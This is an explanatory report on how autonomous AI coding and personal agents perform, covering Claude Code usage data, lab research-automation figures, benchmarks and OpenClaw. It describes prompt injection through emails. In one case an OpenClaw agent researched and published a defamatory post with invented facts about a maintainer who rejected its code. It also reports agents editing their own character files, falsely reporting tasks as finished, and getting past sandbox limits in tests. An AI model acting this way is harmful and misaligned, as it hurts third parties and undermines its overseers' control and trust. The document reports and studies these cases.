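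Claude Code asks for approval before every action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

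Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These frequencies don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn does what would take a person nearly four hours, so the longest turns may already be close to the model's limit. The median turn is far below that limit, but many short turns may be small requests.

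People may give an agent more or less autonomy than it can handle. A programmer who could safely leave an agent alone for an hour may still approve each command individually because a mistake could delete a customer's data. Another may approve everything in advance and leave the agent with a task it can't do, as some AutoGPT users did overnight in 2023. The length of an unsupervised run is therefore weak evidence of how competent the agent is.

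Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a better picture of which decisions people keep for themselves. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions. The study excludes runs with no user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so it understates how much the agent does alone.

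Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. "Verified" means there was hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached this standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The small gap between occupations is some support for the idea that goal-directed autonomy is becoming easy for anyone to use. But the larger gap between novices and more experienced users is evidence that a person who understands the task still supplies part of the competence.

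### Research inside the laboratories

AI companies are unusually well placed to use agents because they have the newest models, plenty of computing power and staff who know the models well. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

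OpenAI's own data show that its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on them at customer prices, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Agents rarely did high-level planning. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out that the 3.1 figure adds up agents running at the same time, so it doesn't mean they produced the work of three researchers. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also bought more computing power, and more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

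The figures on human help are more informative about autonomy. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) also reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully over six months had needed at least one human intervention. This count leaves out the failures. If agents had succeeded at 80% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% of them without help.

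*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model). So an agent may be ready to do some parts of a researcher's job alone but need close supervision on others.

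Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*, citing the Associated Press, reports that the share is 26%. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from beginning to end after a high-level instruction, with people supervising. Claude also collaborates on about 90% of the work, doing large amounts under close guidance. Anthropic does not claim that Claude works fully autonomously yet.

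These numbers can't be combined with OpenAI's because Anthropic measures a share of all research work, while OpenAI counts tasks of a given length. An agent can also "lead" a task in which people intervene several times. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, though they have used the same data to argue for more public scrutiny. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators into the company to monitor such figures.

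### An outside test of research tasks

A test run outside these companies suggests that much depends on whether an agent keeps trying. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave 17 models 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each began with a program that worked but could be much better, and the agent had to improve it. On tasks about speed, the score was

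s = ½ × log(B / m) / log(B / R),

limited to between 0 and 1, where B is the original running time, R is the time of a human expert's solution and m is the agent's. If the original took 100 seconds and the expert's version took 10, an agent that also reached 10 seconds would score 0.5, and one that reached 1 second would score 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36. An agent's persistence in measuring, editing and measuring again predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Many agents stopped after a little exploration, while others used all their time without producing a valid solution. Good agents differed from bad ones on these tasks partly through ordinary goal-directedness, as they kept working while there was still time to improve the result.

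An agent can see at once from a running time whether a change helped. Research usually has no such number, and the results have to convince other researchers. As KultureGeek notes, an autonomous researcher would also have to spot an important problem, interpret an ambiguous result and decide on the next experiment. AUTOLAB gives the agent both the problem and a way to measure progress, so a high score is weak evidence that people could leave those decisions to the agent.

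### Whether reliability is the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that reliability, rather than peak ability, limits autonomy. An agent may do a task brilliantly once, but a user can leave it unsupervised only if it does the task properly nearly every time.

A rough calculation shows how high the standard can be. If an agent succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes time c, and an unnoticed failure costs time L, then checking is worthwhile as long as

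(1 − p) × L > c.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to check each project. If missing a fault loses a client 11.5 hours, the length of the median project, checking saves time until the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. A client might need longer to check, because the evaluators had a professional's version for comparison, but even if checking took an hour, the threshold would be 91%. An agent's success rate could therefore rise from 16% to 90% and someone would still need to check everything it produced. That person would have much less to reject, though, so the agent could be very useful long before it could be used without having its work checked.

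The AUTOLAB scores give some idea of whether reliability is catching up. Each agent had three attempts at every task, and Xu and colleagues report both the average and the best. The best attempt indicates what the agent can do when things go well, while the average is closer to what a user would get. For four open-weight families, they tested an older model and its successor:

| Older and newer model | Average of three | Best of three | Gap |
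|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro, V2.5-Pro | 0.37, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| MiniMax M2.5, M2.7 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.43 | 0.12, 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, 3.6 Plus | 0.37, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.39 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Both scores rose in three of the four families, but the gap between them hardly narrowed in any. METR's figures for 2025 show a similar pattern. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the length of tasks the models could complete half the time grew almost fivefold, while the length they could complete 80% of the time less than doubled, though estimates for individual models are noisy.

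Reliability is improving too, but more slowly. Most average scores in the table rose, and the automation rate on freelance projects, which counts finished work rather than the best of many tries, rose sixfold in nine months. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The strongest model in AUTOLAB, Claude Opus 4.6, also had one of the smallest gaps, 0.08, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.4. If these trends continue, unreliability will delay autonomy but not prevent it.

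The length of the delay will vary with the work. Where a test can catch a failure, a scaffold can have the agent try again, so an agent that is right only most of the time may be good enough. Anthropic estimated that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls by agents using its models through its public API, and that only 0.8% of all the calls were irreversible. Most agents are therefore working where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo. In the freelance projects, though, the agents tended to overrate their own work, and the automated judge accepted more than twice as much of it as people did.

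## OpenClaw and agents anyone can run

In early 2026, many people used a program called OpenClaw to give an agent access to their email, calendars and messages, even though a sent email is harder to take back than a change to code. OpenClaw began as one developer's side project, much as AutoGPT had three years earlier.

Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that Steinberger had spent 13 years building a company that formatted PDFs, and that OpenClaw took him an hour. The hour presumably covers only a first prototype. Binns (2026) describes OpenClaw as a "weekend project" that Steinberger released in November 2025. He wrote a scaffold that works with other companies' models and trained no model himself, although Roytburg calls OpenClaw a model. It was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January. According to freeCodeCamp's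 *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it passed 100,000 GitHub stars within a week that month. AutoGPT had collected 44,000 in seven days.

### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as of February, describes a central program called the gateway that connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the permitted tools and "skills" (written instructions for particular jobs), and sends them to a language model. The default agent, pi, can write code and run programs. It is apparently the same lean scaffold in which GPT-6 Astra did best on Li and colleagues' command-line tasks.

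In outline, the program does this:

```
wait for a message or for the timer
prompt = instructions + skills + tools + history + (message or checklist)
repeat:
    reply = MODEL(prompt)
    if reply contains a tool call: run it and add the result to prompt
    otherwise: stop
send reply to the user, unless nothing needs attention
```

An OpenClaw agent repeats the ReAct loop, and its instructions and memory are ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, lists one file for the agent's character and values, one for rules of conduct, one for long-term memory, and a log for each day. The agent reads these files when it starts a session, and now and then copies important points from the logs into long-term memory. It can edit any of them, including the one that describes its character.

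The timer lets the agent start work without a request. According to OpenClaw's April 2026 documentation, the scaffold calls the model every 30 minutes by default and has it read a checklist, which might include looking for urgent email. The standard prompt tells the model to follow the checklist strictly and not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code, which the scaffold discards, so the user sees nothing. The scaffold skips the call if the checklist is empty, but if there is no checklist at all, it calls the model anyway and leaves it to decide what to do.

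| | AutoGPT (2023) | OpenClaw (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The user types in goals | A message from the user, or the timer |
| Instructions | Up to five goals in a fixed prompt | Text files that the agent can edit |
| Memory | A search for similar past steps, plus files | Daily logs, a long-term memory file and the chat history |
| Tools | Twenty fixed commands | Any program on the computer, including ones the agent installs |

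Little of this required a better model. A programmer could have added a timer to AutoGPT with a few lines of code, and AutoGPT could already save notes in files. The timer makes the agent more autonomous, because it lets the agent act when nobody has asked it to, but it doesn't make the agent better at reaching a goal.

How much an agent gains from being able to run any program depends on its model. In the campsite example, AutoGPT got stuck because it had no command for selecting dates on a web page. An OpenClaw agent can write a script that selects them, or install a tool that does. But GPT-4 also had a command line in METR's plain loop, and it succeeded at only about 30% of the tasks. Running OpenClaw on GPT-4 would show more directly how much the newer models contribute, but the comparison would be awkward because an OpenClaw conversation can grow to about 100,000 tokens, and the version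 of GPT-4 that most AutoGPT users had could take in about 8,000.

### What users and researchers found

Most people seem to have wanted OpenClaw for modest tasks. *Agents Unleashed* lists managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders. The use that drew attention was more ambitious. freeCodeCamp reports that the developer AJ Stuyvenberg had his agent handle emails with car dealers for several days, and that it negotiated $4,200 off the price. Such negotiation depends on how other people behave over time, and LeCun's argument suggests language models should do this kind of work badly. But this is one success that Stuyvenberg chose to publish, and he might have got a similar discount himself.

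Bau Lab describes agents that dealt with missing tools on their own. When they needed email, they installed a program that connects to an encrypted mail service, set it up, began sending messages and wrote down how they had done it. After a restart removed some software that their browser needed, they worked out what was missing, reinstalled it and wrote a script to keep the problem from happening again. The agents probably wrote parts of the lab's page themselves, since it lists "a website about itself" among the things they have built. According to the page, one agent also emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

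Security failures worried researchers most. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of incoming emails in the same prompt, and it may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, which is called prompt injection. AutoGPT had the same weakness whenever it read a web page, but an attacker could usually do much less damage through it than through an agent that holds its owner's passwords and can send messages in the owner's name.

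*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues, selected from more than 25,000 posts and 358 issues labelled as security problems. These numbers can't show how often agents are attacked, since people post about problems they have noticed. The study helps explain why the problems are hard to fix. An ordinary software weakness becomes a different kind of failure when the model's reasoning, its memory, its plugins and its owner's credentials interact. The researchers grouped 543 user suggestions into seven strategies and concluded that a safe installation needs several layers of defence.

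Dania Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, thinks OpenClaw can't be made fully safe. She argues that a user who makes it safer by removing its powers has "rebuilt ChatGPT with extra steps". This is Bengio's claim in reverse, and it implies that the access that makes the agent useful also makes it risky. The software developer Scott Shambaugh quotes her in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on The Shamblog about what an OpenClaw agent did to him in February 2026.

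### A rejected code change

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which he explains that poor contributions from coding agents had become a burden on maintainers. The project therefore required a person to be involved in every change and show that they understood it.

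An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue that the project had labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite.

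The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the owner's statement and the agent's character file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026). The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders for almost everything, and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After being told of the angry reactions, the owner wrote only that the agent should act more professionally, and left it running for another six days.

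The character file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. The file contained nothing malicious and no tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It also invited the agent to revise it, and the owner did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. If the agent wrote that line, this is a second way for an agent to drift from its goal. Arike and colleagues studied drift that builds up in the context window, which a fresh session would clear, but a change to the character file carries over into every later session.

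The agent's account published the attack, but it is less clear that nobody asked for it. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this activity as good evidence that an agent was working by itself, and points out that it researched and wrote the attack too fast for a person. But the owner could have sent it instructions at any time, and nobody can verify an anonymous statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent.

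If the most likely account is true, the agent was highly autonomous without being especially competent. It researched a maintainer, wrote a post of about 1,100 words attacking them, and published it without anyone's approval. But the post contained invented facts, and it did nothing to meet the project's requirement for a person who understood the code.

### Small models on one computer

MJ Rathbun's owner rented models from several companies and switched between them so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids monitoring by these companies altogether, but models small enough for an ordinary computer have usually made poor agents. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether a better scaffold can make up for a small model's weakness.

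They ran four open-weight models with roughly 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters in their own scaffold, Mingbird, and in three existing ones. The 18 tasks included fixing a bug, cleaning a data set, writing a user manual and planning a software release. A program scored the files the agent left behind on a scale from 0 to 1. Each combination of model and scaffold ran once per task, with the models' separate reasoning mode switched off.

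| Scaffold | 2 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| opencode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| agent-mini | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Mingbird earned at least half credit in 68 of its 72 runs, and goose, the next best, did so in 48. Half credit is a generous standard, since Mingbird's finished product still failed at least one check in 26 of the 72 runs. The 0.09 for agent-mini reflects a technical failure, because most of its runs ended within about half a minute.

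With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 runs on the three existing scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although the agent had at least 90, and 31 scored zero. Small models tend to report that they have finished when the required file doesn't exist. When the model reports that a task is complete, the Mingbird scaffold checks the files and the plan, runs the task's own tests if there are any, and keeps the model working if something is missing. It had to do this at least once in 40 of its 72 runs.

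Wang and Huang tested these checks on 18 other tasks not used in developing Mingbird. The smallest model averaged 0.86 with everything switched on and 0.71 with five of the six checks and reminders switched off (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.06 to 0.25). Adding an instruction for the model to verify its own work had no detectable benefit in any of the four scaffolds. As with Kimi K3 in Li and colleagues' tests, checks helped more when a program carried them out.

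The results also bear on Brilliantov and colleagues' hypothesis that models now learn in training to do what scaffolds used to do for them. Mingbird beat its best rival by 0.55 with the smallest model and by no more than 0.13 with any larger model, as one would expect if larger models already do for themselves what Mingbird does for small ones. But each size was a different model with different training, so the comparison can't show whether size or training reduced Mingbird's lead.

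The score of 0.89 probably overstates Mingbird's performance, because Wang and Huang wrote the scaffold, the tasks and the scoring program, and had tuned one of Mingbird's features on one of the tasks. On the fresh tasks, the smallest model still scored 0.85 in Mingbird and 0.33 in goose, so the large gap at that size is probably real. Mingbird's advantage was much smaller when they ran an outside test of customer service with the 4-billion-parameter model. Mingbird completed 86% of those tasks, and the benchmark's own simple agent completed 79%. In the two hardest of the test's three areas, the difference could have been due to chance.

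A later release of Mingbird had more features but did worse than the version in the table. With the smallest model, its score on nine of the original tasks fell by 0.13, and it did not improve on any of them. Liu similarly found that adding planning and memory did not produce a better agent.

Small models can do damage as well as useful work. Wang and Huang tested whether Mingbird's limits would protect the computer from an agent that tried to get past them. The agent succeeded in 3 of 44 cases with the 2-billion-parameter model and in 14 of 44 with the 4-billion-parameter model.

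### What it costs to keep an agent running

Anyone who rents a model pays for its tokens, and an agent with a timer uses them even when it has nothing to do. One that wakes every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day. If the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time, at OpenClaw's own figure of about 100,000 tokens, the daily total is

48 × 100,000 = 4.8 million tokens.

Starting each wake-up in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per wake-up, or at most 240,000 a day. At the $0.03 per thousand tokens that AutoGPT's users paid for GPT-4 prompts in 2023, the wake-ups would have cost $144 a day without fresh sessions and between $3 and $7 with them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, they would cost $4.80 a day without fresh sessions and between 10 and 24 cents with them. The documentation also suggests using a cheaper model for wake-ups.

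The work itself costs more than the wake-ups. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per command-line task in the lean scaffold that Li and colleagues tested, and Brilliantov and colleagues' plain loop used about $12 of model time in 24 hours. An individual can afford that for an occasional task, but an agent that runs on a leading model every day could cost several hundred dollars a month.

### Building, running and training

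One person can build a scaffold in a few days, as Steinberger did, and others can then copy it for free. Making a scaffold reliable takes longer. Mingbird has about 12,000 lines of code, and its developers found four faults that its 625 automatic tests had missed. Still, two people wrote it with some help from language models, using their own equipment and no outside funding.

Starting somebody else's scaffold takes even less work. Bau Lab used a tool that sets up an OpenClaw agent on a rented server with a single command. Using one safely is harder. In January 2026, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who didn't know how to use a command line. Version 2.0, released that August, made installation easier but left the sandbox off by default.

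Running a capable model takes either money or hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Results from the simulated vending business suggest a similar gap, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 earned slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading closed models of February. OpenClaw also works with open-weight models, and two of Bau Lab's agents use one, Kimi K2.5.

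But the four-month gap applies to the largest open-weight models, which hardly anyone can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each one is compressed to four bits, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A university or a company can run something close to the leading models on its own machines, while a person with one computer has to make do with a much weaker one or rent.

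Training a model to act still takes a well-funded organisation, because the attempts and the practice tasks are expensive. Steinberger did no such training, and neither did Wang and Huang. They used models that large companies had already trained and then either rented out or released.

Bengio's sentence about giving ChatGPT agency and goals takes the model as given, so it depends only on the scaffold. His argument about risk also depends on people being able to run a capable model that its developer can't switch off, which today means an open-weight model and enough hardware to run it. Neither claim depends on ordinary people training anything, as long as some organisation keeps releasing models it has trained to act. If those releases stopped, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but the four-month gap would begin to grow.
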